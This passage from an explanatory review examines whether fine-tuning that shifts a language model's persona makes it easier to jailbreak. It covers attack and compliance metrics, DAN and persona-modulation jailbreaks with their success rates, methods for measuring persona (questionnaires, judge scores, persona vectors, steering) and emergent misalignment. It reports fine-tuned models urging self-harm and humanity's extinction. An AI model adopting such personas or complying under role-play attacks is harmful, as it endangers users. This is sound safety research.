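# Persona shifts in fine-tuned language models and their link to jailbreak susceptibility

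## What is a model's persona, and why might it matter for jailbreaks?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People who talk to one through a chatbot meet a fairly steady character, with a tone, traits, apparent values and a description of itself. Researchers call this character the model's persona. Companies and private users often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can change the persona as well as the skills they wanted to teach. A lasting change of this kind is a persona shift.

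Chat models also refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many early jailbreaks asked the model to play somebody else, which first suggested a connection with persona. If playing a character can make a model stop refusing in one conversation, fine-tuning that permanently changes its character might make it easier to jailbreak in every conversation. This reasoning conflates a change of character, a loss of refusals and greater vulnerability to adversarial prompts, but a model could in principle show any one of these without the others.

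### Many characters, one default

Developers make a chat model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining, where they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of mostly human writing. To predict well, the model needs some grasp of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story about a man whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he also wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what both of them want. The essay compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters but is not any of them.

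*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that the term "persona" remains vague in the research literature and defines it more strictly as the set of underlying characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. Likewise, a model that refuses a request in one setting and grants it in another has not necessarily changed persona.

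A pretrained model makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training called post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), post-training can include fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly), and training against a written specification of good conduct. Post-training produces the assistant persona, the helpful and harmless character that a chat model shows by default.

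Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines this character from those the model could already produce. Anthropic researchers found some evidence for this in the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how strongly the model is expressing its assistant persona. The axis looks much the same before and after post-training, and in the pretrained models it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. If Marks and colleagues are right, the other characters remain available after post-training, and further training or a well-chosen prompt might make the model adopt one of them.

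### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example prompts with the answers it should produce, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}), the total surprise of the answer given the prompt. Pretraining has the same objective, but Lambert explains that in fine-tuning, developers leave the prompt out of the sum so that the model learns only to answer, and they make smaller updates to the weights. OLMo 2's peak learning rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning. Even so, a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. The formula has no term for character or safety, so unless the examples themselves address these, any effect on them is a by-product of making the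 answers more probable.

Many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, or LoRA, because changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction to it, so the model computes with W + (α/r)BA. A and B are thin matrices, the rank r is their shared narrow dimension, often between 8 and 64, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and afterwards the user can merge the correction into W or remove it. The adapter's small size puts no useful limit on how much it can change the model's character.

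### Attack success and direct compliance

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′ instead. Under this definition, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the attacker submits P′, and the direct compliance rate is the share it answers when someone submits P unmodified.

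In a hypothetical example, two models receive the same 100 harmful requests, and the attack never makes a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

| | Answers when asked plainly | Answers under attack | Gain from the attack | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 18 of 98 (18%) |
| Model B | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 5 of 60 (8%) |

Model B has the higher ASR and is the more harmful model to deploy publicly, but the attack changes its behavior much less. It would have complied with most of the same requests if asked directly. Model A is more susceptible to jailbreaks, meaning that it complies more with adversarial prompts relative to its direct compliance rate. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model, measures only the ASR and sees it rise from 20% to 45% cannot tell whether the training made the model easier to trick or more likely to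 comply with harmful requests in general.

Real models differ in this way. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models a large set of forbidden questions, both plainly and inside jailbreak prompts they had gathered online. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the plain questions and 99.8% with the most effective prompt. Dolly, an early open model from Databricks trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, went from 85.7% to 93.9%. Some attacks backfired. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote a set of political campaign emails when asked plainly but declined when the same request was inside a jailbreak prompt.

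Papers do not always label jailbreaks and direct compliance separately. *Objective Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, reports an "attack success rate" for requests made with no attack, which measures direct compliance. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) separates the two. It studies when role play reverses a refusal, so it keeps only the requests that a model refuses when asked plainly.

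Studies also define a successful jailbreak differently. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer, however poor, while Shen and colleagues require an answer to the actual question rather than a general description of the subject. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counts an answer as a success only if four out of five judge models (language models that score another model's answers) rate it as harmful. In one of his test campaigns, the panel confirmed just 15.5% of the successes that a single automatic scorer had flagged. Success rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, and differences within one study are more informative.

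Four public collections of requests recur in this research. AdvBench contains about 500 harmful instructions and about as many harmful strings for a model to reproduce. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, mostly text requests and the rest involving images, along with a classifier for scoring the answers. StrongREJECT contains 313 questions that a model should refuse and a grader that scores how specific and convincing each answer is. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful behaviours matched with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, and a public archive of attack prompts. Experimenters can use the same requests without an attack to measure how often a model complies with plain harmful requests, or with one to measure how often the attack succeeds.

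### Why role play raised the suspicion

The best-known early jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, told ChatGPT to become a character exempt from OpenAI's rules. In the prompts Shen and colleagues collected, it first appears in a Reddit post of 8 January 2023. Users rewrote it for months and posted it on other sites. Its basic form stopped spreading after October 2023, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching against it. Of the 15,140 shared prompts in the collection, 1,405 were jailbreaks, and most of these resembled ordinary prompts for games and storytelling, which made them hard to filter by meaning.

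Writing such prompts by hand was slow, so Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used GPT-4 to write them. For each of 43 kinds of harm, GPT-4 proposed five personas likely to comply with a harmful request, then wrote three prompts to induce each persona. The prompts raised the share of GPT-4's own answers that were harmful from 0.23% to 42.48%. The same prompts raised it from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% for the open model Vicuna-33B. These figures are probably underestimates, since the automatic classifier used to label the answers missed about a third of the harmful ones.

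The effect is strikingly large, but it combines cases where the persona overcame a refusal with cases where there was no refusal to overcome. In the second kind, the test question seems harmless and the persona makes the reply harmful. For example, GPT-4 in character gave a sexist reply to a question about the roles of men and women in society.

It is also unclear whether the character alone explains why role-play attacks work. Wei and colleagues explain DAN through what they call competing objectives, without any theory of persona. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, as well as to be safe. DAN sets the first two aims against safety by giving the model many instructions and prescribing an opening for each answer. Once an answer has begun compliantly, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. Chowdhury and colleagues split role-play prompts into a persona,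 a fictional scenario and a closing block of task instructions, and tested all eight combinations. The effect of each part depended on which others were present. An attack that names a character may therefore get much of its effect from the instructions around it.

### Role-play attacks on newer models

The fixed templates of 2023 now rarely work against the strongest commercial models. Franco tried six, including DAN-style role play, on 7,826 harmful requests. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against its Fable 5. These rates combine all six templates. The others are mostly encodings and similar disguises, so the rate for role play alone could be somewhat higher.

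Success rates rose to 8.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for the later Fable 5.1 when a second language model searched for a working prompt and revised it after each reply. A single persuasive reframing, such as role play, an appeal to authority or a hypothetical case, succeeded in 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% of attempts, respectively. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the last figure calls for caution. He also found that Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under the search attack mostly because it often returned no reply. Among prompts that got a reply, the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate on the two models, 9.7% and 10.1%.

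Other tests also show progress, but not equally across models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. Role play still works to some extent against milder rules. In *SHAPE* (2026), which tests tutoring systems built on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, role play generally worked better than ciphers, forced openings, restrictive instructions and emotional pressure.

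Commercial systems often use separate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. Most experiments on persona shifts use open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters without such classifiers, and old role-play prompts still get these models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. These results apply to the model itself and may overstate the danger in a product with other defences.

### Three rival explanations

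A role-play prompt changes the model's character for one conversation without changing its weights, so even a perfectly effective one would not settle the question about fine-tuning. When training changes the character instead, there are three main possibilities.

Refusing may be part of the assistant character, as discretion is part of being a good doctor. Marks and colleagues, for example, treat Claude's reluctance to answer harmful queries as a preference of the Assistant. Training that pulls a model towards another character would then weaken its refusals, even if the training data contained no harmful requests. The most natural candidate for such a shift is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Prompted characters provide some support for this idea. Anthropic reports that personas near the Assistant rarely complied with harmful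 requests, while some of those farther away did so at substantial rates. But some distant personas still refused, so the effect must depend on which character replaces the Assistant as well as how far the model has moved. Marks and colleagues also doubt that attacks using strings of near-nonsense found by automated search work by changing who the Assistant is. A persona shift might therefore make a model more vulnerable to role play but not to such strings.

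Alternatively, fine-tuning could damage the persona and the refusals separately. Post-training produces both, and further training might weaken both, especially if it is long or aggressive. The two would then rise and fall together across a set of fine-tuned models even though neither caused the other, and repairing the persona would not restore the refusals. Evidence from inside models suggests that the two are at least partly distinct. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a role-play attack succeeded 38.0% of the time when refusal was strengthened, 79.5% when the persona was suppressed, and 17.5% when both were done together. Chowdhury and colleagues found that under successful role play a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal associated with refusing fades at the point where the answer begins. This could mean that refusal is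 a separate mechanism, but it fits equally well with a character who knows that the request is harmful and does not care.

Persona and refusals may also be largely unrelated, so that a model could become sarcastic or poetic and still refuse the same requests as before. Lambert describes researchers who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into several personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone, but every version declined to help. The example covers only one plain question and fairly mild personalities, so it is evidence about direct compliance, not about jailbreaks.

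Each of these possibilities may hold in some cases. For example, a shift towards sarcasm might be harmless while a shift towards malice is not. To tell which applies, researchers need to change the character while keeping the harmful content and the amount of training fixed, or restore the character and check whether the refusals return. They also need to measure how often the model complies with harmful requests both with and without an attack. A new character that is willing to help with anything would raise direct compliance, so an attack would add little, as with Model B. A new character that still refuses direct requests but gives in more easily under pressure would look like Model A. Only that result would show that a persona shift had made the model more susceptible to jailbreaks.

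## How is a persona shift measured?

Researchers need to measure a model's character separately from its refusals to learn whether a change of character makes it easier to jailbreak. If they ask a fine-tuned model to help plan a robbery and score the reply for malice, a model that helps will probably score as more malicious than one that refuses. The persona score would then rise with the direct compliance rate, even if the model's behavior in every other conversation stayed the same. A better test uses questions that any version of the model would answer, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work.

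Researchers can measure a persona shift by scoring the text a model writes or by examining its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes. The second method usually depends on the first, because researchers find the activations that go with a trait by starting from answers they have already scored for it.

### Questionnaires

Psychologists often measure personality by asking people how well each statement in a list describes them, and researchers have given the same lists to language models. The most widely used lists cover the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Others cover the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness).

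Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, built a test battery, PERSIST, around one questionnaire of each kind, the Big Five Inventory (44 statements) and the Short Dark Triad (27 statements). The model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and its score for a trait is the average over the relevant statements. Agreeing with some statements lowers the score, which keeps a model that agrees with everything from scoring high on every trait.

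Many of the original statements make little sense for software, so PERSIST also includes reworded versions. "Is depressed, blue" becomes "Focuses on negative aspects", and "I'll say anything to get what I want" becomes "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal". Tosato and colleagues treat these versions as a preliminary check, because nobody has validated them the way psychologists validated the originals.

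The TRAIT benchmark uses questions about specific situations. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), it has 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and the Dark Triad. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an extraversion question about how to restart a conversation with someone. Two of the four options are outgoing, such as striding over and offering a high five, and two are reserved, such as joining the person quietly.

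Questionnaires can detect the effects of fine-tuning. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on answers to three Dark Triad questionnaires, then tested them on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data. Models trained on the opposite of the dark answers averaged 1.89 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for the untrained baseline. Models trained on the dark answers scored significantly higher than before. However, the models trained to be narcissistic and psychopathic scored highest on Machiavellianism, at 3.81 and 3.96 respectively, so their results reflected the direction of the training but not the specific trait. The test also had much the same format as the training, so these scores alone cannot show that the models' character changed outside questionnaires.

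### The probability of a matching answer

Recording only the answer a model chooses can hide a large change. For example, fine-tuning might raise the probability that a model says "yes" from 10% to 45% when someone asks whether it enjoys manipulating people, but its most likely answer would still be "no".

Researchers can capture this by reading the probabilities directly. For each question, they decide in advance which answer fits the trait. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, do this for a set of training statements: an agreeable character agrees with "I love to help others" and disagrees with "I insult people". P(match) is the probability that the model gives to the trait-consistent answer, usually averaged over many questions:

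P(match) = (1/N) Σ p(aᵢ | qᵢ),

where qᵢ is one of N questions and aᵢ is the answer that fits the trait. If a model gives 0.60 to the matching answer, 0.20 to the opposite answer and the rest to other words, P(match) is 0.60. Some researchers would count only the two permitted answers, which makes it 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

Measures of this kind need many questions with a known matching answer. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* describes how language models can write such questions, including simple yes/no ones, and reports that crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. *Alignment Pretraining* uses answer probabilities more coarsely, taking the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice. It repeats the TRAIT questions in six formats so that the result doesn't depend on any single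 format.

P(match) takes little compute to calculate and involves no random sampling, but it usually depends on the first word or letter of an answer. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to open its answers differently could therefore change the score without changing the model's character.

### Scoring free answers with a judge

Users mostly see a model's persona in ordinary prose, which has no answer key. Researchers therefore ask open questions and have a judge model rate how strongly each reply shows a trait, from 0 to 100. The Trait Expression Score (TES) improves on a single rating by using the judge's uncertainty. Before the judge writes a number, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the TES is the average of the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, give the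 formula as

TES = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability the judge gives to score s, and both sums run from 0 to 100.

Suppose a judge rating a reply for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) gives probability 0.20 to a score of 70, 0.50 to 80 and 0.10 to 90. The remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are not scores. The numerator is 14 + 40 + 9 = 63 and the denominator is 0.80, so the TES is 78.75. Without the division, the reply would score only 63 because of the probability given to tokens that are not scores.

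Su and colleagues drop a reply if the judge's probabilities for all the numerical scores add up to less than 0.25. This avoids basing a score on a few stray probabilities. But if fine-tuning makes a model produce more replies that the judge cannot rate, the average TES before and after training will cover different sets of replies, which makes the two averages harder to compare. A TES of 50 can also mean either that the judge put most of the probability on scores near 50, indicating a moderate trait, or that it split the probability between 0 and 100.

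The same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave each reply a separate misalignment score. The score counts only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or plainly unethical acts, so a reply that is merely rude or incorrect does not qualify. Researchers can use both scores to distinguish a model that has become sycophantic from one that has become malicious.

People mostly agree with such judges when the contrast is large. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) had two people compare pairs of replies where the judge had scored one reply below 20 and the other above 70. They agreed with the judge in 86 to 97% of cases, and humour was the hardest trait to rate. These were easy pairs, so the result is only weak evidence that judges can measure a smaller shift, such as from 30 to 40. A reply's fluency might also influence its trait score. To check for this, *Steering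 at the Source* (2026) limited its human comparison of trait scores to replies that the judge had rated as highly coherent.

Some studies use the term "persona shift" more broadly. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures it with existing tests of toxicity, truthfulness, gender bias, emotional intelligence and dangerous knowledge. These tests would detect some changes of character, but their scores also depend on the model's factual knowledge. A model that scores lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common falsehoods, may have become less honest or may have lost some of that knowledge. A model could also become sarcastic, timid or vain without any of these scores changing much.

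### Finding a persona vector

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in this space that corresponds to one character trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed the usual method for finding one, and *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) builds on it. For a trait such as sycophancy, the steps are as follows.

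1. Researchers write contrasting system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One tells the model to be sycophantic and the other tells it to avoid sycophancy. They also write questions that give the trait a chance to appear. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write both, and kept the questions for finding the vector separate from those for testing it.
2. The model answers the questions under each prompt, and a judge scores the answers. Researchers generally discard answers that do not follow the prompt, such as blunt replies from a model told to flatter.
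3. They record the activations at one layer for every token of each answer and average them. This gives one average point for the sycophantic answers, h₊, and one for the others, h₋. Ma and colleagues report that activations from the answers carry a stronger signal than activations from the prompt.
4. They subtract one average from the other to get the persona vector, v = h₊ − h₋. The questions are the same on both sides, so their subject matter largely cancels out.
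5. They repeat this at several layers and choose one, typically by testing where adding the vector changes the model's answers most. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) searched in this way across layers and strengths for 53 traits in two open models.

The method requires the model to act out the trait, so malice can be hardest to measure in models with strong refusals. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did not produce evil answers when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt. With no evil answers to average, the researchers took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and tested it in the original.

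Refusals can also distort a vector. If a model tends to help with harmful requests under the "evil" prompt and refuse them under the opposite prompt, subtracting one average from the other gives a vector that mixes malice with refusal. A later finding that models with more "evil" activations refuse less would be partly circular. Using harmless questions reduces this problem.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, offer a different way to find directions linked to personas.

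### Measuring a shift along the vector

Once researchers have a persona vector, they can measure how far any activation lies along it. They first divide v by its length to get a vector u of length 1. The projection of an activation h is then the dot product h·u, which multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. For a fine-tuned model, the persona shift along the trait is

shift = (h_tuned − h_base)·u,

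where h_base and h_tuned are the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions at the same layer.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the sycophantic answers average (5, 4) and the others average (2, 0). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector u is (0.6, 0.8). If the original model's normal answers average (1, 2), their projection onto u is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If fine-tuning moves that average to (3, 3), the projection becomes 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2. The shift towards sycophancy is then 4.2 − 2.2 = 2.0.

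Suppose a different dataset moves the original model to (5, −1). The model has moved 5 units, more than twice as far as the other fine-tuned model, but its projection is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2, the same as before training, so it has not shifted along the sycophancy vector. The total change in a model's activations is therefore a poor measure of persona shift.

Ma and colleagues convert a projection into a score from 0 to 100. They first have a judge score the answers from the two contrasting prompts, then measure where the model's normal answers fall between them. In the example, the original model is one-fifth of the way from the non-sycophantic average to the sycophantic one, measured along the vector. If the judge gives those two sets of answers average scores of 10 and 90, the original model scores 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 26. The calculation assumes that normal behaviour lies roughly on a line between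 the extremes, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

The measured shift depends heavily on which questions the models are asked. *The Assistant Axis*, which tracks models through long conversations, found that the latest user message strongly predicted where the next reply would fall along its main persona direction (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). If the original model were given coding questions and the fine-tuned model emotional ones, the comparison would mostly measure the difference between the questions.

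Two models usually write different answers to the same question, so differences between their activations reflect the words as well as the models. To separate these effects, an experimenter can also have both models read the same fixed answers. Any remaining difference comes from how each model processes the text.

Persona vectors for different traits can overlap. If the vectors for sycophancy and dishonesty have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a shift of 2.0 purely along the first also appears as a shift of 1.2 along the second. Shifts in several traits may therefore be a single change measured several times.

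### Steering

Steering uses the same vectors to change a model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αu, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. In the example above, setting α to 5 moves the original model's activation from (1, 2) to (4, 6) and raises its projection from 2.2 to 7.2. A negative α moves it away from the trait. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

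Steering is a good test of whether a direction corresponds to its label. If adding a supposed extraversion vector makes answers more outgoing and subtracting it makes them more reserved, the direction influences the trait. *PERSONA* (2026) tested both ends of each Big Five trait at four steering strengths. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rated the trait as steadily more pronounced as the strength increased. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found broadly similar curves when GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b scored the same steered answers. The basic effect therefore does not depend on one company's judge, although models trained on similar text may share some mistakes.

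Steering a model strongly with a vector degrades its writing. A trait may seem to disappear only because the model has become incoherent, so careful studies score coherence as well as the trait.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers one trait that researchers chose in advance, while the Assistant Axis covers the model's default character as a whole. *The Assistant Axis* constructs a separate axis for each of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

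The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write a list of 275 roles, from gamers and consultants to oracles and hive minds. Each role had five system prompts, and the model being studied answered the same 240 questions under each, for 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the questions as itself, either with a neutral instruction such as "Respond as yourself" or with no instruction.

A judge then sorted the answers by whether the model had fully adopted the role, shown some of the role's features while still calling itself an AI, or not played it at all. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role play separately, and kept only averages based on at least ten answers. This left 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

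To see how the roles differed, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction arranged the roles very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and leviathans were at the other. The models' default character was almost at the edge of the first group, but it was closer to the middle on the other directions the researchers checked.

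The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default character minus the average activation for all the fully played roles. This axis closely matches the main direction from the earlier analysis, but they recommend the subtraction because the main direction might represent something else in another model. In Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end of the axis, while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" lie towards the other end.

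Steering confirmed that the axis affects how the model describes itself. When the researchers asked Qwen, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it said Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical or theatrical prose in Llama and Gemma.

The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not malice. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers as a demon. Researchers need other measures to identify which character has replaced the Assistant in a fine-tuned model. The axis also leaves out most of the variation in a model's activations. On ordinary chats, all the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of it.

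### How far can self-reports be trusted?

Tosato and colleagues gave PERSIST to more than two dozen models, with up to 250 different question orders and 100 rewordings of each question. In most of the experiments they removed random sampling, so any variation came from how the questions were presented. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Smaller models were generally less consistent. Answers were just as unstable when the questions were reworded for AI, so the instability is not simply due to the original questions being written for humans. Asking models to reason before answering mostly made their answers vary more.

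These standard deviations are for individual questions. Each Short Dark Triad trait has nine statements, so if the errors were independent, averaging the nine scores would cut a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.1. The errors may not be independent, because one early answer can influence all later ones. Still, noise of this size can't explain the fall from 2.73 to 1.89 in the Dark Triad experiment. Small changes after ordinary fine-tuning are much harder to trust, especially if each model was tested only once.

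*PTCBENCH* (2026) measured models' traits five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. This is still compatible with the PERSIST results, since a model can answer one version of a test consistently and give different answers to another. Researchers comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should at least keep the test's wording and order the same, and preferably average over many versions.

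A consistent self-report may still be wrong. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared what 25 models reported about themselves with the advice they gave. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. The models answered in their own words but were told to commit to one action, and a judge identified which one they recommended.

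For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, so that an obviously correct choice would not hide a model's own tendencies. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is not conclusive, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to choosing the impulsive action half the time. The rankings are stronger evidence of a mismatch, because models that reported more of a trait than others often did not show more of it. However, the study tests advice, and a model might recommend boldness to users while acting cautiously itself.

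Self-reports can also miss a change that observers notice. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters of different intensities through long conversations. The models' descriptions of themselves barely changed between the 6th and 18th turns, while observers' ratings of how strongly they showed the most intense characters fell by as much as 4 points on average.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is even more sceptical. One problem it lists is that models' answers do not group into the same underlying traits as people's. If so, a model's "neuroticism" score may combine answers that are barely related in the model, even if they are closely related in people.

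*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that self-reports can still be useful when they are specific. The Big Five traits are too broad to predict what a model will do in a particular task, and questions about the exact behaviour predict this better. Giving a model a persona made its self-reports more consistent but did not bring them closer to its behaviour. The study also recommends asking for the self-report and testing the behaviour in separate conversations, because a model that has just described itself as cautious may act cautiously to match.

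### Are activation measures better?

Ma and colleagues tested four methods on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: two standard Big Five questionnaires, ratings of free answers, and their own score based on model activations. They ran each method with ten sets of prompts. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B on three of the traits when the wording or choice of questions changed. Each cell gives the mean score out of 100 and the standard deviation.

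| | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged free answers | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

The activation score varied least for every trait and model, although judged answers varied almost as little for agreeableness. This stability would help researchers detect persona shifts too small to distinguish from noise in questionnaire scores.

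A stable score is not necessarily accurate, since a method that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable. The four methods' extraversion scores for the same model differ by more than 20 points, and the smallest standard deviation does not show which score is right. The activation score is probably stable partly because of its design, which sets both ends of the scale using answers to strongly worded prompts and keeps results within that range. Any bias in the judge that scores those answers also affects the activation score. Researchers would still need to check, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did for self-reports, whether models with higher activation scores behave differently.

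Activation measures also require access to a model's internals, which companies do not usually give to users of commercial models. This is one reason most studies of persona shifts use open models.

### What a persona vector can show about causes

A persona vector used as a probe reads activations without changing them, so it can show correlation but not causation. For example, *The Assistant Axis* measured the link between a persona's distance from the Assistant and its harmful answers by having models adopt different roles for one turn of a conversation, then asking a harmful question in the next. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role prompt could have caused both the distance and the harmful answers, and all of these roles came from prompts rather than fine-tuning.

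The same problem arises when researchers use persona vectors to predict which fine-tuned models will be vulnerable to jailbreaks, because training may have damaged the model's persona and its refusals separately.

If steering the original model with the "evil" vector makes it refuse less, that is causal evidence that the direction can affect refusals, but fine-tuning might still have weakened them in some other way. A more direct test is to subtract the fine-tuned model's shift along the vector and see whether its refusals return. If they do not, the shift may have accompanied the loss of refusals without causing it, or the vector may have captured only part of the new character. Activation capping, which limits how far a model can move from the Assistant persona, is a related intervention.

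## How does fine-tuning move a model's persona?

Fine-tuning can change a model's character a great deal, even though few fine-tuning datasets mention character. A company that trains a model on legal questions or computer code usually wants to teach it a new skill, but the training can also change its character. In the best-studied case, emergent misalignment, training on bad answers about one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on many others. Researchers have used this effect to study what changes inside a model when its persona shifts, and they disagree about whether "persona" describes the change well.

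### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer whose code had a security hole. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes typical flaws, such as code that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The answers never mention the flaw or express a wish to harm anyone.

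The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told some users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who needed money fast and argued that humanity should be wiped out. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

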